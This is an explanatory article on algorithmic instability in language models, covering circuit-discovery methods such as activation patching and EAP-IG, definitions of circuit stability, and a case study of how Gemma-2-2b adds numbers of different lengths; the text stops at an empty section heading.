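# Algorithmic instability in language models: when a small change to a task changes how the model solves it

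## How researchers find the parts of a model that solve a problem

A language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. Many language models can add two numbers this way, but their accuracy is uneven. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google DeepMind, on sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each. For the same two lengths, its accuracy could differ by more than 20% depending on whether the longer number came first or second. The order hardly matters to a person who has learned column addition. The model might have one method that sometimes fails, or it might use different methods for different kinds of sums. The second possibility is algorithmic instability, in which a small change to the task changes how the model solves it.

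Researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a model has changed methods, because a single flawed method can also do better on some sums than on others. They therefore look inside the model to try to work out what computations it performs and which of its parts perform them. This field is called mechanistic interpretability.

### What the model receives and what it produces

Before the model sees any text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word may be one token and a rare word several. The model then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write an answer of more than one token, it adds one token to the text and predicts again, so it writes from left to right.

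Tokenizers split numbers differently. Gemma-2's tokenizer splits every number into single digits, according to the Gemma Team's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024). Llama-3, a family of open models from Meta, has tokens for whole numbers of up to three digits. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) gives the example "147 + 255 =". The first Gemma, which has the same tokenizer as Gemma-2, receives eight tokens (1, 4, 7, +, 2, 5, 5, =) and has to write the answer as 4, then 0, then 2. Llama-3 receives four tokens (147, +, 255, =) and can write 402 in one step.

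When a model groups digits in threes, the same token can have different place values in longer numbers. Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left and leaves any remainder at the end, as *IGC* (2025) reports, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45, while 123456 becomes 123 and 456. The last digit of the token 123 stands for hundreds in the first number and thousands in the second. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a consequence of this in OpenAI's GPT-5, which also groups digits in threes. It added more accurately when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which left no one- or two-digit token at the end. However, models with single-digit tokens tended to misalign the two numbers more often overall, so single digits aren't necessarily the better choice. Both schemes remain in use. Qwen2.5, an open Chinese model, uses one token per digit, and token counts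 from September 2026 in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) suggest that two Claude models use groups of three.

If a model handles four-digit and six-digit numbers differently, the tokenizer may be part of the reason. Gemma-2 is convenient for comparing short sums with long ones because a longer number only adds more tokens of the same kind.

Writing from left to right makes addition awkward under either scheme. In 147 + 255, the answer begins with 4 only because 7 + 5 produces a carry, which raises the tens column from 9 to 10 and so produces another carry into the hundreds. A person who works from the right finds these carries before writing the 4, but Gemma has to write the 4 first.

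Because the basic version of such a model simply continues text, researchers usually show it the format they want with a few solved examples. This is a few-shot prompt. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, used two examples per prompt:

```
15 + 85 = 100
65 + 12 = 77
43 + 90 =
```

The examples are the same kind of problem as the question, here adding two two-digit numbers. They only make the model most likely to continue with just a number, without changing its weights.

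### Heads, layers and circuits

Gemma-2-2b turns each token into a list of 2,304 numbers and sends these lists through 26 layers. Each layer contains eight attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At the equals sign, for example, a head can bring in information about a digit several tokens earlier. An MLP works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there.

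These components communicate through the residual stream, a running total at each position. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each component takes the total as its input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities. Since all the components add to the same stream, the output of an attention head in layer 3 can affect one in layer 20 without passing through any component in between.

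That arrangement lets researchers draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from one node to a later one that can use its output. Even small models have many edges, and the count depends on how finely researchers divide the model. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has 32,491 by the count in Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Gemma-2-2b has more than 79,000 in Sun's version of the graph, which splits each attention head into four nodes.

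A circuit is the part of this graph that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. Hanna and colleagues define it as the smallest such part, though in practice nobody checks every smaller candidate. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say that researchers typically test only whether the components they found are enough to account for the behaviour. An algorithm is the procedure that the circuit carries out, such as column addition with carries or looking up a memorized answer. A list of the circuit's attention heads doesn't identify the algorithm, because someone still has to work out what the heads do.

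### Activation patching on one sum

The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching. An activation is a component's output during one run of the model. Researchers replace that output with the one the same component produced on a different input, then measure how the model's prediction changes.

For example, Gemma-2-2b might be given the sum 43 + 25 after a couple of solved examples. The correct answer is 68, so the first digit should be 6. The probabilities below are invented, but a real experiment would have the same form.

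1. The clean run. The researcher gives the model "43 + 25 =" and saves the output of every component. The model gives 6 a probability of 0.90 and 8 a probability of 0.02.
2. The corrupted run. The researcher changes one digit, to "43 + 45 =", where the answer is 88. Now 6 gets 0.03 and 8 gets 0.89.
3. The patched run. The model runs on "43 + 45 =" again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one attention head with the output saved from the clean run. All later components recompute their outputs from there. Suppose the probability of 6 rises from 0.03 to 0.48.

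The gap between the first two runs was 0.87, and patching this head closed 0.45 of it, a little over half. If patching another head moves the probability only to 0.04, that head probably has little to do with the difference between the two sums. The researcher repeats the third step for each component and averages the results over many pairs of prompts.

Here the patches can only find components that respond to the 2 becoming a 4. The two prompts share the number 43, the plus sign and the format, so a head that detects an addition problem does the same thing in both runs. Swapping its output changes nothing, and the experiment misses it. Sun and colleagues changed their prompts more broadly, by drawing another random sum with the same numbers of digits and a different answer. This can detect components that respond to any of the digits, but it would still miss one that only registers how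 long the numbers are. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring and broad ones for confirming a circuit that someone has already proposed.

### Restoring and disrupting

The example above put a clean output into a corrupted run. Researchers call this denoising, and it tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the correct behaviour. They can also put a corrupted output into the clean run. This is noising, and it tests whether the correct output is necessary for the behaviour. If noising the same head lowers the probability of 6 from 0.90 to only 0.70, the model loses less than a quarter of the behaviour, even though the head's clean output restored about half of it in the corrupted run. In that case, other components presumably carry some of the same information.

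The two directions are asymmetric. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with two toy circuits in which components A and B feed a third component, C.

- Suppose C needs both A and B. Restoring only A achieves nothing, because B is still corrupted, and the same holds for restoring only B. Disrupting either one breaks the behaviour. Noising finds both components and denoising finds neither.
- Suppose C needs only one of them. Restoring either A or B is now enough, while disrupting one does no harm because the other is still intact. Denoising finds both and noising finds neither.

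The second case occurs in real models. Some attention heads act as backups that become active when a researcher disables the usual ones, which makes the usual ones look less important than they are. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of what was lost.

In denoising, restoring the clean output of one late component can bring back the whole answer, even though earlier components did most of the computing. The late component's clean output already contains the results of the earlier components that fed it. The result of a patching experiment therefore depends on whether researchers restore components or disrupt them. In the published work on addition in Gemma-2-2b, Sun and colleagues restored components in 2024, and Sun disrupted them in 2025.

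The apparent effect of a patch also depends on how it is measured. The example uses probabilities because they are easy to read, but they exaggerate some effects and hide others. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda put most trust in the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one. It can still mislead, because a patch that only damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement.

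A single patch therefore proves little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning, calls for several kinds of evidence together. Restoring the components should bring the behaviour back, removing them should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to examples that the researcher did not use to find the circuit.

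### Estimating thousands of patches at once

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each patch. With 79,000 edges and 1,000 pairs of prompts, that comes to 79 million runs. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating each patch's effect.

The estimate uses gradients. A gradient says how steeply one quantity changes when another changes slightly, and standard software computes the gradients for every edge in one backward pass through the model. Let *L* be the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference, and let *e* be the activation on some edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the effect of corrupting that edge as

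$$L(\text{edge corrupted}) - L(\text{clean}) \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

The estimated effect is the distance the activation would move multiplied by the slope at the clean starting point. This is a first-order estimate, which treats the curve as a straight line. If an activation moves by 3 units and the slope is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. Two forward passes (one clean, one corrupted) and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every edge at once. When applied to edges, the method is called edge attribution patching (EAP).

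The estimates are inexact because real curves bend. On one task, Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of actual patches and found only a weak match (an R² of 0.27, where 1 would be perfect). The estimates were about twice as large as they should have been. Even so, across three tasks the method did better overall than a slower automated one at recovering the edges that earlier researchers had identified.

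The worst error comes when the slope at the clean point is zero. For example, an activation might be 10 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, with a metric that rises one for one with the activation until the activation reaches 5 and then stays flat. Corrupting the edge would lower the metric by 5. But the slope at 10 is zero, so attribution patching multiplies the change of 10 by zero and gives the edge no importance.

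Hanna and colleagues fixed this by taking the slope at several points between the corrupted and the clean input and averaging. They borrowed the idea from an older technique called integrated gradients, hence the name EAP-IG. The score of an edge becomes

$$(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\left(x_{\text{corr}} + \frac{k}{m}(x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{corr}})\right)}{\partial e}$$

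where *x* stands for the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens, and *m* is the number of steps. If the activation in the toy case moves in step with the input, five steps measure the slope at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The first two slopes are 1 and the rest are 0, so the average is 0.4 and the estimated drop is 4. The true drop is 5, so the estimate is still off, but the edge no longer disappears.

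Hanna and colleagues also settled on five steps for real models, and Sun used the same setting for Gemma-2-2b. In the original tests on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG improved most on plain EAP where plain EAP failed outright. When the task was to make a verb agree with its subject, EAP found no usable circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. EAP-IG also works when researchers measure a patch's effect by KL divergence, which is how far the patch shifts the model's whole set of output probabilities. Plain EAP cannot use this measure because both the shift and its slope are zero at the clean point.

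Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a version of this method has the best average score on MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, call the method the state of the art but show that a new batch of prompts can give a different circuit. They propose a refinement, CEAP, that weights each slope by how far the activation moved in that step.

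### Faithfulness

After scoring the edges, the researcher chooses which ones to keep as the circuit, usually those with the largest positive or negative scores, and then checks whether the circuit can do the task. This check is called faithfulness. The model runs on the clean prompt, with edges in the circuit carrying the values computed in that run and all other edges carrying their values from the corrupted run. If the circuit is right, the answer should hardly change.

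To put the result on a common scale, Hanna and colleagues use

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

Here *b* is the full model's score on the clean prompts, *b′* is its score on the corrupted ones, and *m* is the score with only the circuit intact (not the number of steps, as above). A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run.

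In the invented example, the score is the probability of 6 minus the probability of 8. The clean run scores 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 and the corrupted run scores 0.03 − 0.89 = −0.86. If a circuit scores 0.70, its faithfulness is (0.70 + 0.86) / (0.88 + 0.86), or about 0.90. A circuit that includes the whole model has a faithfulness of 1, so faithfulness means little without the circuit's size. Hanna and colleagues aimed for a faithfulness of at least 0.85 with 1 to 2% of the edges, which is roughly 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small.

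Faithfulness can also go above 1. Some attention heads consistently make the correct answer less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out will outperform the full model. Such a circuit is better at the task but describes the model less accurately. Hanna and colleagues therefore rank edges by the size of their effect, whether it helps or hurts, and Wu and colleagues measure how far the score lies from 1 in either direction.

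## What it means for a model's method to be stable

A researcher who finds one circuit for four-digit sums and another for eight-digit sums needs a rule for how much difference counts as a change of method. The two circuits will differ at least slightly, since Wu and colleagues showed that even a new batch of prompts for the same task can change a circuit. Sun and colleagues proposed a rule in 2024, and Sun proposed another in 2025.

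### The largest distance between circuits

Adding two numbers is a task, and a subtask is one part of it, such as adding a four-digit number and a two-digit number. With one to eight digits in each number, addition has 64 subtasks. Let *T* be the set of subtasks, and let alg(*m*, *t*) be the smallest circuit that explains how model *m* solves subtask *t*. Sun and colleagues call the model ε-algorithmically stable if

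$$\sup_{t,t' \in T} \rho\big(\text{alg}(m,t'),\, \text{alg}(m,t)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here ρ is a distance between two circuits, and ε is a threshold that the researcher picks. The supremum (sup) of a finite set is just its largest value. In other words, the researcher compares every pair of subtasks and finds the pair whose circuits differ most. If even that pair is within ε, the model is stable, and otherwise it is algorithmically unstable. With 64 subtasks there are 2,016 pairs, and one of them is enough to make the model unstable. (Learning theory has an older and separate notion of algorithmic stability, which concerns how much the result of training changes when the training data change slightly.)

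The definition works with many distances. A simple one uses Jaccard overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write it as

$$J(C^i, C^j) = \frac{|E_{C^i} \cap E_{C^j}|}{|E_{C^i} \cup E_{C^j}|}$$

where *E* is the set of edges in each circuit. Two circuits of 200 edges that share 100 have an overlap of 100/300, or a third. The distance is then 1 − *J*.

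It's hard to say what counts as a low overlap. If two circuits each contained a random 5% of a model's edges, their overlap would be about 0.03. Rai and colleagues compared circuits of that size across variants of the same task. The median overlap was 0.54 when each circuit also worked on the other variant, and 0.45 when neither did. Both values are far above chance and close to each other, so they don't give an obvious threshold for low overlap.

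### Soft circuits and average similarity

To compute a Jaccard overlap, a researcher first has to decide which edges belong to each circuit. Sun avoided that decision with the soft circuit, which gives every edge a score:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt and *y* the correct answer. *M*(*x*) is the model's normal output, *M*₍ₑ₎(*x*) is its output when the researcher disrupts edge *e*, and *L* measures performance. The score is the change in *L*, averaged over the problems in the subtask. Since the researcher disrupts one edge at a time, an edge the model uses can still get a low score if other edges compensate for its loss.

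Sun compared soft circuits by Spearman rank correlation. The researcher ranks all the edges by their scores on one subtask, ranks them again by their scores on another, and checks how well the two rankings agree. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no consistent relation. For *n* edges without ties it equals

$$1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *dᵢ* is the difference between the two ranks of edge *i*.

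Every edge counts equally in this formula, including those that hardly affect the answer. The ordinary circuits Sun drew for Gemma-2-2b contained the top 200 of more than 79,000 edges, so over 99% of the ranking concerns edges outside the circuit. Two subtasks could use the same 200 edges and still have a low correlation because the other edges are ranked differently. Jaccard overlap has the opposite weakness, since it leaves out everything below the cutoff and all differences of rank above it.

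Sun's definition of stability uses partitions. A partition is a way of dividing a task into subtasks that don't overlap, for example by the number of digits or by whether the sum needs a carry. For a collection 𝒫 of partitions, a model is ε-circuit stable if

$$\inf_{S \in \mathscr{P}} \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\big[K(c_s, c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon$$

*K* is the similarity of two soft circuits, which Sun measured with Spearman correlation throughout. For each partition, the researcher draws two subtasks at random, each with a probability equal to its share of the task. The partition's value is the average similarity between the two subtasks' circuits over all draws. The infimum (inf) is the lowest value across the partitions in the collection, and the model is stable if that value exceeds ε.

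The threshold ε changed from a maximum distance in 2024 to a minimum similarity in 2025, so a higher value is now stricter instead of looser. Sun also replaced the worst pair with an average so that researchers need not decide in advance which skills matter, but the average gives little weight to rare subtasks.

But the weights can be very uneven. If someone draws both numbers uniformly from 1 to 99,999,999, then 81% of the sums have two eight-digit numbers, and two random sums belong to the same subtask about 67% of the time. Because a subtask always has a similarity of 1 with itself, the average would be about 0.67 even if the circuits of different subtasks were uncorrelated.

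For a single pair of subtasks, Sun defines α-equivalence: two soft circuits are α-equivalent if their similarity is at least α.

### A toy example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model has five edges. A researcher divides addition problems equally into two-digit, four-digit and eight-digit sums, then measures how much disrupting each edge lowers the probability of the correct answer.

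| Edge | Two-digit sums | Four-digit sums | Eight-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

If a circuit consists of the two highest-scoring edges, two-digit sums use edges 1 and 2, while four-digit and eight-digit sums both use edges 2 and 3. If it consists of the top three, two-digit and four-digit sums both use edges 1, 2 and 3, while eight-digit sums use 2, 3 and 4.

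| Pair of subtasks | Jaccard, top two edges | Jaccard, top three edges | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit and four-digit | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Four-digit and eight-digit | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Two-digit and eight-digit | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Under the 2024 definition, with 1 − *J* as the distance, the largest distance between two-edge circuits is 0.67, so the model is unstable at ε = 0.6 and stable at ε = 0.7. With three-edge circuits, the largest distance is 0.50, and the model is stable at both thresholds. At ε = 0.4, the model is unstable with either circuit size, but the two-edge circuit changes when the task goes from two digits to four, and the three-edge circuit changes when it goes from four to eight.

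The 2025 definition gives nine equally likely draws of two subtasks, three of which pair a subtask with itself. The average similarity is (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.7 + 2 × 0) / 9, or 0.64, so the model is stable at ε = 0.6 but not at ε = 0.7. If eight-digit sums made up 80% of the task and the other two subtasks 10% each, the same model would have an average of 0.79 and be stable at ε = 0.7 as well.

Now suppose the researcher divides the same sums by whether they need a carry. If this model's circuit depends only on length, and both groups contain the same mix of lengths, both groups have the same average scores. Their correlation is 1, and the model looks perfectly stable. Taking the infimum detects the instability only if the collection also includes the partition by length. Sun chose the partitions for addition by hand, from prior knowledge of the task.

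The example also shows that α-equivalence isn't a true equivalence relation, because it isn't transitive. At α = 0.6, two-digit sums are equivalent to four-digit sums and four-digit sums to eight-digit sums, but two-digit sums are not equivalent to eight-digit sums. If researchers link every equivalent pair and treat each connected group as a cluster, all three subtasks end up in one cluster, even though two-digit and eight-digit sums have a correlation of zero.

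A circuit is an average over many prompts, so it can hide differences between real subtasks, as it does between the carry groups. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing addition problems with a task in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to state which object was in which box. The single circuit they found for the mixture had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for circuits found for each task separately. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the mixed circuit apparently contained two mechanisms, which its faithfulness alone would not reveal.

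Rai and colleagues suggest using the data to group the prompts. Their method scores every edge on each prompt separately, clusters prompts with similar scores, and then finds a circuit for each cluster. This removes some guesswork, but clustering algorithms tend to find differences, so they treat the clusters as hypotheses and test whether each cluster's circuit works on prompts in the other clusters.

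The size of the parts being compared also matters, because the same model could look stable to a researcher who compares attention heads and unstable to one who compares neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, with circuits made of individual neurons. The component circuits were consistent within a task but overlapped heavily with those for other tasks. Few neurons recurred within a task, though disabling a task's neurons hurt performance on that task far more than on any other.

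### Phase transitions

In an unstable model, Sun and colleagues call any pair of subtasks whose circuits are at least ε apart an algorithmic phase transition. They point out that every unstable model has at least one, because instability means that some pair is more than ε apart. Finding a phase transition is therefore the same result as finding instability, except that it also identifies which pair of subtasks is involved.

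Under this definition, a phase transition can be gradual, unlike the freezing of water, and the two subtasks don't have to be neighbours. Rai and colleagues found a gradual case in Qwen2.5-7B when they listed eight objects in boxes and asked the model about each in turn. Circuits for neighbouring positions had Jaccard overlaps of 0.60 to 0.76, and the overlap fell steadily as the positions got further apart, reaching 0.41 between the first and the eighth. With 1 − *J* as the distance and a threshold of 0.5, the first and eighth positions are a phase transition, even though the distance between neighbouring positions is never more than 0.40. To show an abrupt change, researchers would have to put the subtasks in order and find one step much larger than the rest.

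In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already used the term in a sense closer to the physical one. They trained many small networks to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, and varied how much each network could use attention. Above a certain level of attention, the networks mostly used a procedure called the Clock, and below it they mostly used another called the Pizza. Both procedures gave perfect accuracy. Zhong and colleagues were comparing separately trained networks, whereas Sun and colleagues studied one trained model on different problems. Still, Zhong and colleagues thought some networks near the boundary might be hybrids. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, later concluded that both kinds of network use the same algorithm.

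### Different inputs, formats and wordings

A researcher can apply these definitions to any two groups of prompts, but the result means different things depending on what changed.

- The inputs may change, as when 15 + 85 becomes 1523 + 8541. This is a new problem with a new answer.
- The format may change, as when 15 + 85 becomes "fifteen plus eighty-five".
- The wording may change, as when "What is 15 + 85?" becomes "Find the sum of 15 and 85."

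Only a change of format or wording leaves the problem itself unchanged. A person may recall the answer to 2 + 5 but work out 4731 + 2586 column by column, and still understand addition. It would be stranger if they needed a new method because the numbers were spelled out. A model's circuits must still differ somewhat between the two formats, since "fifteen" and "15" are different tokens and the model has to read both. The interesting comparison is between the computations that follow once the model has read the numbers.

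Swapping the two numbers is a borderline case. 5 + 43 has the same answer as 43 + 5, but only because addition is commutative, and the model may not have learned that.

Rai and colleagues varied the complexity of their tasks (two people in a sentence or three), the domain (names or single letters) and the syntax (active or passive). Changes in complexity and domain alter the inputs, while changes in syntax alter the wording. Comparing four-digit with eight-digit sums in Gemma-2-2b changes only the inputs, so it cannot show that the model solves the same problem in two ways.

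### Behaviour, algorithm and implementation

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. In Marr's example, a child who adds from right to left and carries digits may use the same algorithm as a cash register, despite their very different physical parts. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to language models.

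A language model's behaviour is the set of answers it gives, which researchers can compare with the ideal solution. A circuit's heads, MLPs and edges belong to the implementation, and Ku and colleagues place activation patching at that level too. Sun and colleagues write "alg" for a circuit and treat a change in its structure as a change of algorithm, so what they call algorithmic stability is strictly the stability of the implementation.

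Sun acknowledges that two different soft circuits may carry out the same procedure, but considers this a strength of the definition. Duplicate machinery makes a model more complicated to describe, and learning theory gives stronger guarantees that simpler models will generalize. This is a reason to prefer a model without duplicates, but it doesn't show that a model with duplicates computes anything different in the two cases.

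The inference can also fail in the other direction, when the circuit is the same but the algorithm differs. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite earlier work showing that one circuit can fit several algorithms and that one algorithm can fit several circuits. They therefore call two descriptions of an algorithm equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other.

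To test this idea, Sun and Toneva used a task with known solutions, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One can sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10, or look for duplicates, since ten numbers from 1 to 10 with no duplicates must include them all. They hand-coded four networks that sort and two that look for duplicates, then made 100 variants of each with different architectures and weights. All of them were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy barely distinguished them.

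They then checked whether a network's internal activations were closer to those of its own variants than to those of another network. A score of 0 means they always were, and 1 means the two networks were indistinguishable by this comparison. Pairs in which both networks sort scored 0.43 on average, while pairs with one network of each type scored 0.01. The test therefore detected a difference in algorithm across many implementations, at least when the researchers had written the algorithms themselves. The test is mainly for comparing two models, but Sun and Toneva also used it to compare GPT-2's ordinary text prediction with its part-of-speech tagging. This is closer to the comparison a claim of instability needs, between one model's algorithms on two kinds of problem.

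### When a model should change its method

Sun and colleagues give addition and division as an example of tasks that need different circuits. If *T* contained both, a stable model would get some answers wrong, because no single procedure solves both kinds of problem. They therefore restrict *T* to addition.

What to expect is less obvious when the problem stays the same but the circumstances differ. A workshop abstract of the same study, *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Large Language Models*, mentions sorting and searching under different assumptions. A program can find a name in an alphabetical list by checking the middle name, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating the process on the other half. In an unordered list, it has to check the names one by one. A program that picks the method to suit the list is faster than one that always checks every name and just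 as general, but it could still count as unstable by the definitions above.

A stable method isn't necessarily a good one. A model that answered 0 to every sum could use the same circuit each time and score perfectly on stability. Sun makes a related point about logical expressions, where adding parentheses only sometimes changes the answer, so a good model should change its circuit only in some cases.

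For addition, Sun argues for stability from the rules of arithmetic. The order of the two numbers doesn't matter, so a model that had learned this could use the same circuit for either order. A long sum also breaks down into one-digit sums, so the model could reuse its circuit for those. Sun also makes a more general argument, using the example of parity (deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s). A model has limited capacity, so if it learned a separate algorithm for every input length, it would fail beyond some length. This is correct for such a model, but it doesn't apply to one that recalls the answers for short inputs and uses a single method that works for all longer ones.

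## Addition in Gemma-2-2b: the main case

The evidence for algorithmic instability comes mostly from two studies of one small model, Gemma-2-2b. Sun and colleagues patched its attention heads in 2024, and Sun's 2025 analysis also covered the MLPs. Both studies compared the 64 addition subtasks in which each number has one to eight digits. Below, "8+2" means an eight-digit number plus a two-digit number.

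### Three groups of sums

Sun and colleagues started with accuracy. They gave the model 1,000 random problems from each subtask, with two solved examples per prompt, and accepted an answer only if every digit was right. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and the model tended to do better when the longer number came first. It fell more slowly when one of the numbers had a single digit. From these patterns they guessed that the model used three kinds of circuit:

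- symmetric, for numbers of equal length (8 subtasks)
- boundary, for sums in which at least one number has a single digit (15 subtasks, including 1+1, which is also symmetric)
- interior, for everything else (42 subtasks)

They then looked for the circuits by activation patching. For each subtask, they took 1,000 pairs of problems, restored the clean output of one attention head at a time, and measured the effect on the probability of the correct digits, averaged over the answer. Gemma-2-2b has 208 heads, so this gave 208 numbers per subtask.

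To compare the lists, they used t-SNE, which plots each list as a point on a flat map and is designed to keep similar lists close together. Subtasks from the same group mostly landed near each other. They also computed the Pearson correlation between every pair of lists, which is high when the same heads have large effects in both. They didn't choose a value of ε, so their report of "sharp" phase transitions is based on how the maps and correlations look.

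The table gives the heads they picked out. "12.4" means head 4 in layer 12, counting from zero.

| Group | Where the influential heads are | Heads named |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Mostly layers 14 to 17, with some in layers 5 and 8 | 0.0, 0.2, 0.3, 12.2, 12.4, 17.7 |
| Boundary, longer number first | One peak in the early layers and one in the later layers | The same heads in layer 0, plus 2.2, 5.5, 5.6, 14.3, 14.7 |
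| Boundary, longer number second | Many more heads, with different ones in the middle layers | None |
| Interior | Spread through the whole model | None, but many middle-layer heads from the other groups recur |

Head 0 in the first layer and head 7 in the last mattered in every subtask. Sun and colleagues suggest that these heads recognize the task and write out the answer, and that the model solves interior sums by combining the symmetric and boundary circuits.

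The 1+1 circuit differed from the others. The proposed explanation is that it retrieves memorized answers and that the other circuits call it like a function in a computer program. This can't be literal recursion inside one prediction, because information passes through the 26 layers only once. The model could still reuse the same heads each time it writes another digit, but nobody tested this.

The three groups came from differences in accuracy, so the match between circuits and accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. It was fair to test whether the circuits would divide into the same groups, and they largely did. But the circuits needn't be the reason the groups differ in accuracy. Circuits and accuracy could both depend on something simpler, such as how hard it is to line up two numbers of different lengths.

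Sun and colleagues also patched only the attention heads, not the MLPs, because they took the common view that heads manipulate tokens while MLPs mainly recall facts. Other researchers have found that MLPs do much of the arithmetic itself. If that holds for Gemma-2-2b, the 2024 results mostly describe how the model moves the digits and could miss a change in how it adds them.

### Five clusters of circuits

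Sun corrected that omission in 2025 by using EAP-IG to score all roughly 79,000 edges, including those into and out of the MLPs. Each prompt now included three solved examples, and the corrupted prompt was again a different sum from the same subtask.

This gave 64 soft circuits. Sun computed the Spearman correlation between every pair, linked the pairs that reached 0.6, and found "roughly five" clusters:

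- equal-digit, such as 4+4 and 8+8
- one-digit difference, such as 6+7 and 7+6
- leading-operand heavy, where the first number is longer, such as 8+3
- trailing-operand heavy, where the second number is longer, such as 3+8
- single-digit, where the second number has one digit, such as 8+1

The equal-digit cluster largely matches the symmetric group from 2024. The old interior group splits into three.

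These clusters depend mainly on the difference in length between the two numbers, and much less on how long the numbers are. The best-known description of the result, in the abstract of the 2024 study, fits this pattern poorly. It gives four-digit and eight-digit addition as its example of two subtasks that the model solves differently. But the study put both 4+4 and 8+8 in its symmetric group, and both are in the equal-digit cluster here. 6+6 and 6+7 fall into different clusters, even though they differ by only one digit.

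However, being in the same cluster is fairly weak evidence that two subtasks are similar. α-equivalence isn't transitive, so the correlation between 4+4 and 8+8 could still be below 0.6. Being in different clusters is more informative, because all correlations between subtasks in different clusters are below 0.6.

As a more concrete check, Sun drew the top 200 edges for three subtasks. The circuits for 7+7 and 8+8 shared many of these edges. The circuit for 2+7 was not α-equivalent to either, although answers to 2+7 are about as long as answers to 7+7.

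### What the thresholds show

The number of clusters increases with the threshold. At 0.4 there is one cluster. Between 0.50 and 0.53 the leading-heavy and trailing-heavy sums separate, and as the threshold approaches 1 each subtask ends up in its own cluster. About 80% of the clusters emerge between 0.58 and 0.79. Sun calls 0.6 a critical threshold because the number of clusters grows quickly from there.

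The number of clusters grows suddenly because most of the correlations that hold neighbouring subtasks together are between 0.58 and 0.79. If the threshold rises far enough, one cluster has to break into 64, which takes 63 splits, and about 50 of them happen in that range. The growth does not reflect an abrupt change in the model's method, which would appear as one unusually large step between neighbouring lengths.

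It also means that 0.6 is near the bottom of the range where the clusters break up, and a somewhat higher threshold would give many more than five. Sun responds that the main groups remain recognizable as the threshold rises, and that they also appear in a t-SNE map, which uses no threshold. These observations support the broad pattern but not the exact number of clusters. The map also used a low setting for the number of neighbours considered for each point, which tends to produce tight clumps.

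Sun interprets the single cluster at 0.4 as a sign that some components matter for addition in general and that no two subtasks rely on entirely separate components. The first claim is plausible, and the two attention heads that mattered in every subtask in 2024 support it. The second doesn't follow, because two subtasks in the same cluster can have a correlation much lower than 0.4.

Some of the shared edges may have little to do with adding, because every prompt contains digits, a plus sign, an equals sign and three solved examples that the model has to read. A comparison with subtraction problems in the same layout would show how much of the similarity is specific to addition, but Sun didn't include one.

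### The order of the two numbers

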